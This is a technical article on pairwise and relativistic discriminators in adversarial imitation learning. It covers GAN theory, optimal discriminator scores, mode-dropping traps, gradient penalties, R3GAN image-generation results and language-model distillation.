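# Pairwise and relativistic discriminators in adversarial imitation of human behavior

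## How a discriminator trains an imitator, and two ways it can judge

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns a behavior from recorded examples, without a written definition of what counts as doing it well. The examples may be photographs, a person's hand movements while opening a door, or an expert's written answers to questions. Each example is called a demonstration, and the model that learns to reproduce them is called the imitator. Adversarial imitation adds a second model, the discriminator, which learns to tell demonstrations from the imitator's output. The imitator learns to produce output that the discriminator cannot tell from demonstrations.

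An absolute discriminator takes one sample and estimates the probability that it is a demonstration. A pairwise discriminator takes two samples and estimates which one is the demonstration. Researchers have tried both kinds on image generators and language models. Those who favor comparison usually hope it will make training steadier or the imitation more faithful. How much comparison can help depends on the mathematics and on where it is used in the training procedure.

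### The training loop

The idea comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) likened the imitator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Progress on either side forces the other to improve, until nobody can tell counterfeit notes from real ones. Their procedure repeats three steps.

1. The imitator produces a batch of samples.
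2. The discriminator receives these together with an equal number of demonstrations, and an update moves its parameters toward the right labels.
3. A further update moves the imitator's parameters so that the discriminator rates its samples as more likely to be demonstrations.

Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one discriminator update with one imitator update. Training the discriminator to perfection in every round would take too much computation, and with a finite set of demonstrations it would overfit, learning the quirks of those examples instead of what they have in common. If the imitator is updated too often while the discriminator stays unchanged, it may turn many different random inputs into the same output. This is an extreme case of mode dropping, in which the imitator never produces some kinds of behavior that the demonstrations contain.

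With images, the discriminator's output varies smoothly with every pixel, so we can calculate directly how each of the imitator's parameters should change. This isn't possible with words in a text or actions in an environment. Instead, the discriminator's output serves as a reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the words or actions that earn more reward more probable. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied this approach to behavior. Its samples are pairs of a situation and an action, some from recordings of an expert and some from the imitator's own attempts. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), which compares more than fifty design choices in such methods, describes the same cycle of letting the imitator act, storing what happened, updating the discriminator, and then updating the imitator.

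Supervised copying, called behavioral cloning in robotics, needs no discriminator. It trains the model to make the recorded action more probable in each recorded situation. But the model trains only on situations that the demonstrator got into. A small mistake takes it slightly outside them, where its next action is less reliable, so errors compound over an episode. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, describe the same mismatch in language models, which continue text from the dataset during training but their own text in use. Adversarial training reduces the mismatch because it is on-policy, meaning that the imitator learns from samples of its own current output. Ho and Ermon found that their method needed few demonstrations but about as many interactions with the environment as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts.

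### Measuring the gap between imitator and demonstrations

Write p(x) for the probability of a sample x under the demonstrations and q(x) for its probability under the imitator. The density ratio p(x)/q(x) is above 1 for things the imitator does too rarely and below 1 for things it does too often. Four measures of the overall gap recur in the literature, one of them in two directions:

- KL divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average of log(p/q) over the demonstrations; it becomes infinite if the imitator never produces something that the demonstrations contain. The reverse direction, KL(q‖p), is the average of log(q/p) over the imitator's output, and becomes infinite if the imitator does something that the demonstrations never contain.
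- Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD(p, q), is ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m is the even mixture of p and q; it is symmetric and never exceeds log 2.
- Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event; a judge facing even odds can be right at most ½ plus half of it.
- Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn q into p.

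Some papers leave out the halves in the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which doubles its value. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) is one of them, and it has an example that shows how differently these measures behave. Let p spread its probability evenly along a vertical line, and q along a parallel line at distance θ. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so it shrinks as the lines approach each other. Total variation stays at 1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence at log 2, and both KL divergences at infinity until the lines coincide. These other measures therefore give an imitator no indication of which way to move when its output does not yet overlap with the demonstrations.

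The direction of the KL divergence matters when no setting of the imitator can reproduce the demonstrations exactly. With enough data, supervised copying amounts to minimizing KL(p‖q), which penalizes the imitator for giving low probability to outputs that the demonstrator produces. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in a toy experiment. The model to be copied chose among the outputs 0 to 9 according to a mixture of bell curves, while the imitator could represent only a single bell curve. Supervised copying spread that curve across all the outputs. Adversarial training with a pairwise discriminator concentrated it on the part of the mixture that one curve could match. The optimal scores suggest that something other than the pairwise comparison caused this concentration.

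### The best absolute discriminator

Suppose the discriminator receives demonstrations and imitator samples in equal numbers and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is a demonstration. The usual loss, cross-entropy, charges −log D(x) when x is a demonstration and −log(1 − D(x)) when it is not. On average, and leaving aside a factor of one half, a particular x then contributes

−p(x) log D(x) − q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

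Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and so

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Goodfellow and colleagues prove this as their first proposition. A neural network normally computes D by passing a raw score z, the logit, through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Inverting the sigmoid gives z = log(D/(1 − D)). For the best absolute discriminator, D*, this logit equals log(p(x)/q(x)), the logarithm of the density ratio.

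Suppose a behavior has two options, A and B. The demonstrations contain A 80 percent of the time, so p = (0.8, 0.2), while the imitator still picks each equally often, so q = (0.5, 0.5). The best discriminator outputs 0.8/1.3, about 0.62, for an A and 0.2/0.7, about 0.29, for a B. The logits are log 1.6 = 0.470 for A and log 0.4 = −0.916 for B. The positive logit means the imitator should produce A more often, and the negative logit means it should produce B less often. Once the imitator reaches (0.8, 0.2), both logits are zero and the best discriminator outputs one half for either option.

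Substituting D* into the loss gives the lowest loss any absolute discriminator can reach, log 2 − JSD(p, q) per sample. Pure guessing gives a loss of log 2, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the most the discriminator can improve on guessing. In the example, the divergence is 0.051, so the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.642. The imitator minimizes the divergence only when p = q.

### The best pairwise score, and what it leaves open

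Most pairwise discriminators also compute a single score s(x) for each sample. They combine the scores of two samples, a and b, using the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which a beats b with probability σ(s(a) − s(b)). If a is the demonstration and b comes from the imitator, the loss is −log σ(s(a) − s(b)). *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) brought this loss to image generation, and losses on the difference between the two scores have since been called "relativistic".

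To find the best score, consider two possible outputs i and j and let d = s(i) − s(j). The demonstration is i and the imitator's sample is j with probability p(i)q(j); the reverse happens with probability p(j)q(i). Together these cases contribute

−p(i)q(j) log σ(d) − p(j)q(i) log(1 − σ(d)).

This has the same form as the absolute loss, with σ(d) where D(x) stood before. The minimum therefore lies where σ(d) = p(i)q(j) / (p(i)q(j) + p(j)q(i)), which rearranges to

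s(i) − s(j) = log(p(i)/q(i)) − log(p(j)/q(j)).

Setting s(x) = log(p(x)/q(x)) satisfies this for every pair. The scores still satisfy it after adding the same constant to all of them, because the constant cancels in each difference.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, state the result as Theorem 4.1 for language models that respond to prompts. For a prompt x and a response y, the best score is

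s*(x, y) = log(p(y|x)/q(y|x)) + c(x).

The offset c(x) can differ between prompts. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so no number of comparisons can reveal c(x). The theorem assumes that every response has some chance of coming from either side and that the score can take any value. Real discriminators only approximate these conditions.

In the two-option example, the pairwise loss fixes only the gap between the scores of A and B, which is log 4 = 1.386. The absolute logits 0.470 and −0.916 have this gap, but so do 1.386 and 0, or 100 and 98.614. An absolute logit of −0.916 is enough to show that the imitator produces B too often, but a pairwise score of 98.614 shows this only when compared with A's score. The gap also changes with the imitator. Ma and colleagues calculate that it is log 16, about 2.77, when the imitator has the proportions backwards, q = (0.2, 0.8). It falls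 to 1.386 when the imitator chooses A and B equally often, and to 0 when it matches the human proportions. Because the target gap shifts with every update, Ma and colleagues keep some of the imitator's earlier answers in the discriminator's training data.

The missing offset does no harm under GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that several of the language-model methods use. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so adding the same constant to every score in the group changes nothing. The constant can matter in control tasks, where a longer episode collects more rewards and so adds the constant more times.

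### Why both have the same ideal solution

One can treat a pairwise discriminator as an absolute discriminator whose samples are pairs. Each pair is shuffled so that position doesn't reveal which item is the demonstration. The pair (a, b) has probability p(a)q(b) if the demonstration comes first and q(a)p(b) if it comes second. Choosing between the two orderings is a classification problem at even odds, so by the earlier result, the lowest possible pairwise loss is log 2 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two orderings. Restricting the discriminator to a difference of scores doesn't raise this minimum, because the optimal discriminator already has that form.

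In the example, half of the pairs contain two As or two Bs, and no judge can do better than guess. In the other half, calling A the demonstration is right 80 percent of the time. The divergence between the orderings is 0.096, and the lowest loss is 0.597. The gain of 0.096 is nearly twice that of the absolute discriminator, but each judgment uses two samples instead of one. The best possible hit rate is 65 percent for both discriminators. With richer outputs, a comparison can achieve a higher hit rate than a single judgment. Its best possible hit rate is never lower, because a judge with two samples can ignore one.

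The two orderings have the same distribution only if p(a)q(b) = q(a)p(b) for every a and b. Summing both sides over b gives p(a) = q(a). In *On Relativistic f-Divergences*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2019) proved more generally that, for a broad class of concave functions of the score difference, the discriminator's best achievable value is a divergence between p and q, so it is zero only when p = q. With the logistic loss, this value is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two orderings.

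So absolute and pairwise judgment have the same solution when data is unlimited, the discriminator is optimal, and the imitator can match the demonstrations. Pairwise judgment can have an advantage only when at least one of these conditions fails.

Advocates of comparison stress failures of optimization most. Tong, Garipov and Jaakkola (2020), in *The Benefits of Pairwise Discriminators for Adversarial Training*, point out that under most adversarial objectives, a suboptimal discriminator can move an imitator away from the data even after the imitator matches it perfectly. They construct a family of pairwise objectives under which an imitator that reaches a match stays there, whatever the discriminator. This guarantee does not extend to every pairwise loss. For example, suppose p and q are both (0.5, 0.5) and a badly fitted discriminator scores A above B. Using the score as a reward moves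 the imitator toward A, and so does Jolicoeur-Martineau's relativistic loss.

Finite data creates a different problem. A recording of an expert covers a tiny part of what could happen, and Ho and Ermon observe that an imitator that matched it exactly would have to avoid every situation missing from the recording. The discriminator has to generalize from the same few demonstrations, and the two derivations don't determine whether judging single samples or pairs makes that easier.

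In practice, imitation is usually imperfect because a neural network can represent only a limited family of distributions. The choice of reward then strongly affects what the imitator learns. Suppose the reward is the logit log(p/q) and the discriminator stays at its optimum. The imitator's average reward is then −KL(q‖p), so training pushes it away from anything that the demonstrations lack but penalizes omissions comparatively little. A pairwise score gives the same result, because the offset adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt. An ideal absolute discriminator with the same kind of reward would therefore also have led to the single bell curve that settled on part of the mixture. Using −log(1 − D) as the reward from the same discriminator changes the target. As Orsini and colleagues set out, this reward corresponds to minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, under which the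 penalty for a single mismatch is always finite.

### Three places where comparison can enter

Papers that describe their discriminator as pairwise or relativistic differ in where they use comparison. It can be part of the discriminator's loss, the imitator's reward, or the discriminator's input.

Chi and colleagues use the comparison only in the loss. They train the discriminator with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the model being copied and one from the imitator. For the reward, the discriminator scores the imitator's response on its own.

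In Jolicoeur-Martineau's image generators, the imitator is also trained by comparison. It minimizes −log σ(s(b) − s(a)), where b is its own sample and a is a demonstration. The discriminator still scores each image separately, but the gradient with respect to s(b) has magnitude σ(s(a) − s(b)). This is close to 1 when the demonstration scores far higher, one half when the scores are equal, and close to 0 when the imitator's sample scores far higher. In the usual absolute version, the magnitude depends only on s(b), so the demonstrations' scores don't affect it.

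Cai and colleagues go further and change the input. Their discriminator is a language model that takes a question and two answers, one from an expert and one from the imitator, reasons about them in text, and names the expert's answer or declares a tie. The imitator is rewarded when the discriminator mistakes its answer for the expert's, and gets partial credit for a tie. Because the discriminator doesn't score each answer separately, it can use contrasts that neither answer shows alone, such as a disagreement between two solutions to the same problem, and its verdicts need not form a consistent ranking. The discriminator is rewarded for naming the expert's answer, not for stating an accurate probability, so an ideal one would (ties aside) always name the answer with the higher density ratio, and its verdict would not show how large the gap was.

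| Method | Discriminator learns from | Imitator's reward or loss uses | Input to one judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues; Ho and Ermon | Single samples | Its own sample | One sample |
| Chi and colleagues | Pairs | Its own sample | One sample |
| Jolicoeur-Martineau | Pairs | Difference between two scores | One sample |
| Cai and colleagues | Pairs | Verdict on the pair | Two samples |

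The distinction limits what an experiment can establish. Chi and colleagues replace their Bradley-Terry loss with cross-entropy and leave the rest of the method unchanged, which tests comparison in the discriminator's loss. The result isn't direct evidence of whether a discriminator that receives both answers as input would judge better.

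## Relativistic losses in image generation, from 2018 to R3GAN

Pairwise losses came into adversarial training through generative adversarial networks (GANs), the image generators that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. In a GAN, the demonstrations are photographs, the imitator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator scores each image. Work on these models between 2018 and 2025 produced much of the theory about comparison and several experiments that change only the loss. It also refined another remedy for unstable training, the gradient penalty, which keeps the discriminator's score from changing steeply with its input. Many experiments use both remedies, so their effects are hard to separate.

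### The argument for comparing images

In a standard GAN, updating the imitator raises the discriminator's output for generated images and leaves its output for photographs unchanged. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued in 2018 that the output for photographs should fall at the same time. The discriminator always receives equal numbers of photographs and generated images, so if every image in a batch looks equally convincing, it should give each a probability of one half of being real. An absolute discriminator can instead rate them all close to 1.

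She contrasted this with minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence directly, which would lower the discriminator's score for photographs from 1 to one half while raising its score for generated images from 0 to one half. The imitator's usual update pushes the score for generated images past one half toward 1 and leaves the score for photographs unchanged.

A related problem affects the discriminator's own learning. A photograph a contributes to the discriminator's gradient with weight 1 − D(a). Once D(a) is close to 1, the photographs have little influence, and the discriminator learns almost entirely from generated images. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggested that training then gets stuck because the discriminator stops learning what makes an image look real. Under a paired loss the weight is σ(s(b) − s(a)), where b is a generated image, so the photographs regain influence when the generated images'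 scores approach theirs.

This argument applies to a discriminator that lags behind the imitator. An optimal absolute discriminator does lower its output for photographs as the imitator improves, so the argument is only a reason to expect smoother training.

In the paired version, the discriminator minimizes the average of −log σ(s(a) − s(b)) over random pairs, and the imitator minimizes the same expression with a and b exchanged. The result for an image therefore depends on its partner, which may be unusually good or bad. Comparing every photograph in a batch with every generated image would remove this element of luck, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size. Jolicoeur-Martineau's averaged version compares each image with the average score of the other kind. Write E for an average over images, and m_a and m_b for the average scores of the photographs and the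 generated images. The discriminator's loss L_D and the imitator's loss L_G are then

L_D = −E[log σ(s(a) − m_b)] − E[log σ(m_a − s(b))]

L_G = −E[log σ(s(b) − m_a)] − E[log σ(m_b − s(a))].

Suppose a photograph scores 8. An absolute discriminator gives it a probability of almost 1, whatever the generated images score. The averaged discriminator also gives it almost 1 if the generated images average −5, but only 0.73 if they average 7. A photograph that scores −3 gets 0.05 from the absolute discriminator and 0.88 from the averaged one if the generated images average −5.

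Other functions can replace log σ, such as the least-squares and hinge losses that some GANs use. Without any such function, the paired loss is just the difference between the scores, which is the loss of the Wasserstein GAN. The Wasserstein GAN has to limit how steeply the score can change, because the discriminator could otherwise increase the difference indefinitely. Jolicoeur-Martineau concluded that the Wasserstein GAN was already relativistic, and that this might partly explain its reputation for stability.

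### What the 2018 experiments found

She trained each model for 100,000 imitator updates on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, and measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the averages and spreads of the features that an existing image classifier extracts from real and generated images. Lower values are better. The table gives the FID under two common training recipes, which differ in learning rate and the number of discriminator updates per imitator update. A dash means she reported no result.

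| Loss | Updates per imitator update | Absolute | Paired | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 40.64 | 36.61 | 31.98 |
| Logistic | 5 | 41.32 | 55.29 | 37.92 |
| Least squares | 1 | 29.53 | – | 30.92 |
| Least squares | 5 | 187.01 | – | 219.39 |
| Hinge | 1 | 49.53 | – | 39.12 |
| Hinge | 5 | 80.85 | – | 37.72 |
| Logistic with gradient penalty | 1 | – | 25.60 | 331.86 |
| Logistic with gradient penalty | 5 | – | 28.13 | – |

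The lowest value, 25.60, came from the paired loss with a gradient penalty. A Wasserstein GAN with the same kind of penalty reached 27.81 with five discriminator updates per imitator update and 83.89 with one. The table doesn't include an absolute logistic loss with the penalty, so we can't tell how much of the result came from pairing. The same penalty made the averaged loss perform much worse.

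Jolicoeur-Martineau then deliberately made training harder. With a learning rate five times higher, the absolute logistic loss worsened to 154.20, while the paired and averaged losses reached 50.95 and 55.55. She also tried changing the optimizer, the normalization and the activation functions. The absolute loss did better than the paired one in all three of these tests, and the averaged loss beat the absolute one in one of them. She used a single random seed throughout and attributed the smaller differences to chance.

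Her strongest evidence came from generating pictures of cats. On 9,304 images of 64 × 64 pixels, the absolute logistic loss went from an FID of 17.50 after 30,000 updates to 310.56 after 40,000 and back to 27.72 after 50,000. From 20,000 updates to the end of the run, the paired loss stayed between 19.03 and 42.05 and the averaged loss between 15.38 and 33.11. At 128 × 128 pixels, the absolute loss got stuck within the first few updates, whereas the averaged loss reached 21.05. Results from a single seed are weak evidence for a difference of four points, but much better evidence that one method trains when the other doesn't.

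At 256 × 256 pixels, with only 2,011 photographs, the averaged loss reached 32.11. The best competing method, an absolute loss with spectral normalization, reached 54.08. Spectral normalization rescales the discriminator's layers to limit how steeply its score can change. Some of the methods that could train at this size produced little variety, so Jolicoeur-Martineau joined two images of the same kind into one input for the discriminator, which makes repetition easier to detect. Her result therefore doesn't show that a relativistic loss prevents mode dropping on its own.

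### Relativistic divergences and the averaged loss

An f-divergence, such as the Jensen-Shannon or KL divergence, measures the gap between two distributions using their density ratio. In *On Relativistic f-Divergences* (preprint 2019, conference paper 2020), Jolicoeur-Martineau proved that the averaged loss, like the paired one, yields a true divergence.

The harder part is to show that the value is positive whenever p and q differ. Her proof uses a discriminator that gives a small score δ to every sample that is more probable under the demonstrations than under the imitator, and 0 to all others. Demonstrations then receive the higher score more often than the imitator's samples do. Because the loss is curved, a wrongly ordered pair lowers the value slightly more than a correctly ordered pair raises it. But for a small enough δ the curve is nearly straight, and the value is positive because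 there are more correctly ordered pairs.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also ranked the divergences by strength. One divergence is weaker than another if it goes to zero whenever the other does, but not the other way round. Arjovsky and colleagues had argued that the weakness of the Wasserstein distance was an advantage, as in their example of the parallel lines. From weakest to strongest, her ranking is the Wasserstein distance, ordinary f-divergences, paired relativistic divergences, and averaged relativistic divergences. Relativistic losses often trained better than ordinary ones despite being stronger, so she concluded that weakness can't be the main reason a loss trains well. She credited the Wasserstein GAN's success to the limit on its discriminator and to the way it compares real and generated data.

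A short calculation contradicts one step of this ranking for the logistic loss. The paired value is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two orderings of a pair, and the total variation between those orderings is at most twice the total variation between p and q. If the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence goes to zero, the total variation between p and q does too, and so does the paired value. The ordinary and paired versions are therefore equally strong by her definition.

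The averaged version is stronger. An imitator might be perfect except for one image in 1,000, which has a blemish that no photograph contains. The discriminator can give blemished images a score of −5,000 and everything else 0. The imitator's average score is then −5, every photograph scores 5 above that average, and the discriminator's loss on photographs falls from 0.693 to 0.007. If the blemish becomes rarer, the discriminator can lower the score of blemished images in proportion and keep the same advantage. So the averaged loss can stay far from its ideal value while the mismatch shrinks to zero, at least if the scores are unbounded.

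The averaged loss also has a statistical problem. It requires the average scores over all photographs and all possible generated images, but a training step has only the averages of one batch. Putting these noisy averages into a curved function biases the result, and averaging over many batches does not remove the bias. For the least-squares loss, the bias is the sum of the variances of the photographs' scores and the generated images' scores, divided by the batch size. In the 2020 version, Jolicoeur-Martineau reported that the bias was negligible for batches of 32 or more, and that correcting it did not improve the images.

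The paired loss has no such bias, because each random pair is a fair sample of all pairs. Comparing every photograph in a batch with every generated image gives the least noisy unbiased estimate, but in her experiments it made the imitator worse. Better estimates of the divergence did not produce better images in either case.

### How one boundary can trap an imitator

Mode dropping needs a separate explanation, because the absolute and paired losses both reach their ideal value only when the imitator covers every mode. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) attributes it to how the imitator moves during training. If training could directly adjust the probability of each possible image, it would not get stuck under the standard GAN loss. In practice, each update moves the generated images themselves, and they can get stuck on the way.

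Take two photographs, x₁ and x₂, and an imitator that produces two images. An absolute discriminator can trap it as follows.

1. Both generated images start far from the photographs, and the discriminator places a boundary between the two groups.
2. The imitator moves its images just across the boundary, where they end up near x₁.
3. The discriminator moves the boundary to separate them from x₁ again.
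4. The imitator crosses the new boundary, which is close by, and the cycle repeats around x₁. Neither image has a reason to travel to x₂.

With a paired loss, the discriminator compares one generated image with x₁ and the other with x₂. A generated image at x₁ can still score far below x₂, even after crossing a boundary near x₁, so there is in effect a boundary near each photograph.

Sun and colleagues calculated the lowest loss a discriminator can reach in each position. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and the imitator's objective is to maximize the loss.

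| Position of the two generated images | Absolute loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both away from the photographs | 0 | 0 |
| One at its paired photograph, one elsewhere | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| Both at x₁ | 0.477 | 0.347 |
| One at each photograph | 0.693 | 0.693 |

When both generated images are at x₁, they share it with one photograph, so the best absolute discriminator outputs one third there. It outputs 1 at x₂, and the loss is 0.477. To recover, one image has to leave x₁ and cross the empty space to x₂, and on the way the loss falls to 0.347. The result gets worse for the imitator before it gets better, so a method that takes only improving steps leaves both images at x₁. Under the paired loss, the image paired with x₂ can make the crossing without lowering the loss, which stays at 0.347 on the way and rises to 0.693 on arrival.

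### What the landscape theorem covers

Sun and colleagues extended this to any number n of distinct photographs and as many generated images. For a broad class of absolute losses, including the logistic, hinge and least-squares losses, an arrangement is a trap if every generated image coincides with a photograph but at least two coincide with the same one. There are nⁿ − n! such arrangements, or 2 for two photographs, 21 for three and almost ten billion for ten.

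Their theorem for paired losses applies if the function of the score difference is concave, has a least upper bound of zero and is negative at zero. A continuous path then leads from any arrangement to a perfect match, and the imitator's objective never gets worse along it. The logistic loss meets these conditions, but the Wasserstein loss doesn't because a plain difference has no upper bound.

Both theorems assume that the discriminator can represent any continuous function and is optimal for every position of the generated images. They also assume that the generated images can move freely. Sun and colleagues extended the results to neural networks under further assumptions, chiefly that the networks are expressive enough and that the imitator can follow any continuous path of images. They noted that the training algorithm may not find a path without setbacks even if one exists. Because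 the path ends in a perfect match, the theorem does not cover imperfect imitation.

The theorem also assumes that each photograph has one fixed partner, whereas Jolicoeur-Martineau's algorithm draws photographs and generated images independently for each update. If the discriminator has to handle all four possible pairs in the two-photograph example, its lowest loss is 0.347 when both generated images are at x₁. The loss falls to 0.173 if one of them moves away, because three of the four pairs then become easy to tell apart, so the generator is trapped again. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that training with fresh random pairs avoids mode dropping, and evidence for that has to come from experiments.

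Sun and colleagues ran an experiment close to their theory, with 100 data points in two clusters, at 0 and 4. Under the absolute loss, the generated points at first gathered near 0. The discriminator's loss dropped to about 0.48, and its outputs were near one third at 0 and near 1 at 4, matching the values calculated for the trap. The generated points eventually reached both clusters under either loss, but under the paired loss they escaped the trap after about 800 updates, roughly three times faster than under the absolute loss.

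They also compared the two losses on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another collection of small photographs. The networks are the same within each row of this table of FID values.

| Data and networks | Absolute | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 49.13 | 33.79 |
| CIFAR-10, plain, spectral normalization | 28.07 | 27.16 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, spectral normalization | 20.13 | 19.31 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, spectral normalization, a quarter of the channels | 45.20 | 31.26 |
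| STL-10, plain | 50.38 | 52.54 |
| STL-10, plain, spectral normalization | 44.06 | 43.88 |

On CIFAR-10, pairing gained more than 15 points with the plain networks but less than one with spectral normalization. Sun and colleagues suspected that spectral normalization removes most of the traps by smoothing the loss landscape. The gain grew again when they made the networks narrower, which fits their view that wide networks escape traps more easily. It was largest, at 30 points or more, on handwritten digits, when they started from a discriminator they had picked because training with the absolute loss went wrong from there. In most of these comparisons, GANs that already trained well gained less from pairing.

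### Why pairing alone may never settle

Getting past the traps doesn't guarantee that training converges. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* with a two-parameter example. Every demonstration is 0, the imitator always outputs θ, and the discriminator gives a number x the score ψx. The solution is θ = ψ = 0.

A demonstration always scores 0 here, so the paired loss, which subtracts that score, changes both parameters exactly as the absolute loss does. Suppose θ is positive. The discriminator lowers ψ below 0 so that larger numbers get lower scores, and the imitator responds by reducing θ. When θ reaches 0, ψ is still negative, so θ continues below 0. The discriminator then raises ψ, and the same thing happens in the other direction. Huang and colleagues proved that θ² + ψ² stays constant if the steps are infinitesimal, so the two parameters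 circle the solution forever.

The remedy is a penalty on the slope of the discriminator's score. Two versions are in common use:

R₁ = (γ/2) E[‖∇s(a)‖²], over demonstrations a,

R₂ = (γ/2) E[‖∇s(b)‖²], over the imitator's samples b.

∇s is the slope of the score with respect to the sample, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the imitator matches the demonstrations, any remaining slope would push it away again, so the score should be flat there. The gradient penalty used with many Wasserstein GANs instead drives the slope toward 1, which keeps the imitator moving even after it matches the demonstrations.

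In the two-parameter example, R₁ and R₂ both equal (γ/2)ψ² and damp the motion of the parameters. Small deviations from the solution evolve at rates given by the eigenvalues −γ/2 ± ½√(γ² − 1). Without a penalty, the eigenvalues are ±i/2, and the parameters circle the solution without converging. Any positive γ makes the real parts negative, so the parameters converge to the solution, either in a spiral or without rotating.

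Huang and colleagues proved the same for more general models. With a paired loss and either penalty, training converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the learning rate is small enough. An earlier proof had established this result, which they called local convergence, for absolute losses with these penalties. Their proof assumes that some setting of the imitator reproduces the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it, so it also does not cover imperfect imitation.

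### Penalties for stability, pairing for coverage

Huang and colleagues used StackedMNIST to separate the effects of penalties and pairing. Each image in this dataset combines three handwritten digits. The 1,000 possible combinations are equally common, and an existing digit classifier can count how many an imitator produces. They trained the same small networks under four objectives.

| Loss and penalties | Combinations produced | KL(q‖p) |
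|---|---|---|
| Paired, R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Absolute, R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, R₁ only | Diverged | – |
| Absolute, R₁ only | Diverged | – |

With a penalty on photographs alone, training quickly broke down under either loss, and for the paired loss no value of γ between 0.1 and 100 prevented this. The theory guarantees convergence only near the solution, and early in training the generated images are far from the photographs. A flat score around the photographs then does little to limit its slope around the generated images, where Huang and colleagues saw the gradients explode. Adding R₂ prevented the breakdown under both losses.

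In this experiment, the two penalties made training stable, but with both in place the absolute loss still produced only 693 of the 1,000 combinations, while the paired loss produced all of them. The divergence shows that pairing also made the proportions more even. An imitator that produced 693 combinations equally often would have a KL(q‖p) of log(1000/693), or 0.367. The absolute loss had a value of 0.927, which means it produced those combinations in very uneven proportions. The result fits the prediction of Sun and colleagues, although their proof doesn't apply to randomly drawn pairs.

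The loss and the penalty may not always have these separate roles. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's cat experiments, relativistic losses made training more stable without a penalty. But she also used no penalty with the absolute losses, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that penalties could have provided much of the same stability.

### How much of R3GAN's quality comes from the loss

Huang and colleagues used the paired loss with both penalties to build R3GAN. They started from StyleGAN2, a successful 2019 image generator whose designers had added many techniques to keep training stable and the images varied. They tested on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, at 256 × 256 pixels. At each stage they trained until the discriminator had processed five million photographs.

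StyleGAN2 reached an FID of 7.52. Removing its special techniques raised it to 12.46, and the new loss then lowered it to 11.65. Modern residual networks lowered it to 9.95, and a further redesign of their building blocks lowered it to 7.05. The loss therefore accounts for 0.81 points of the 5.41-point total improvement, about 15 percent, and the architecture accounts for the rest.

Even the 0.81 reflects both pairing and the R₂ penalty, because the stripped version already had R₁ and the change of loss added the other two. Huang and colleagues suspected that the old networks were limiting the new loss's performance, and they argued that only the loss's stability had let them modernize the networks. They may be right, but testing this would require a run that combines the new networks with the old loss, and their sequence doesn't include one.

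With longer training and tuned settings, R3GAN scored 2.75 on the same faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It also did better than several diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps. R3GAN needs only one pass through its network. Recall measures how much of the variety in the photographs the generated images cover. R3GAN's recall was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2. Across datasets, its recall was similar to or slightly lower than that of diffusion models.

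### Later tests with the same loss

A cleaner comparison of the losses comes from work on speeding up diffusion models. In *GAS*, Oganov, Bykov and colleagues (2025) trained a procedure for generating images in a few steps so that it imitated a slower one with more steps. They kept the diffusion model fixed and trained only the timing of the steps and the weights that combine their results. The imitator had very few trainable parameters, and with four steps it could not reproduce the slower procedure's images exactly.

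Oganov and colleagues' basic method minimized the difference between the two procedures' images for the same starting noise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many categories, this gave an FID of 7.87 with four steps. Adding an absolute adversarial loss lowered the FID to 6.49, and adding a paired loss instead lowered it to 5.38. Both versions used the same training settings and gradient penalties on real and generated samples, so pairing improved on a method that already had penalties. The comparison covers only one dataset and one number of steps, and they did not report how much results varied between runs.

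They also measured coverage, but only for the basic method and the paired loss. Recall rose from 0.63 to 0.76 with the paired loss, while precision, the share of generated images that look like the slower procedure's, stayed at 0.90. Without the same figures for the absolute loss, it is unclear whether pairing or adversarial training in general increased coverage.

On faces, the adversarial loss helped only when the imitator was good enough to produce realistic images but too limited to copy the slower procedure's images exactly. With four steps, the paired adversarial loss made the faces more realistic, improving the FID from 10.70 to 7.86. But they were slightly less faithful copies, as the average distance between each image and the one it was meant to copy grew from 0.116 to 0.127. With ten steps, the imitator could follow the slower procedure closely, and the adversarial loss made almost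 no difference to the FID (2.66 against 2.67). With one or two steps, it made the FID worse.

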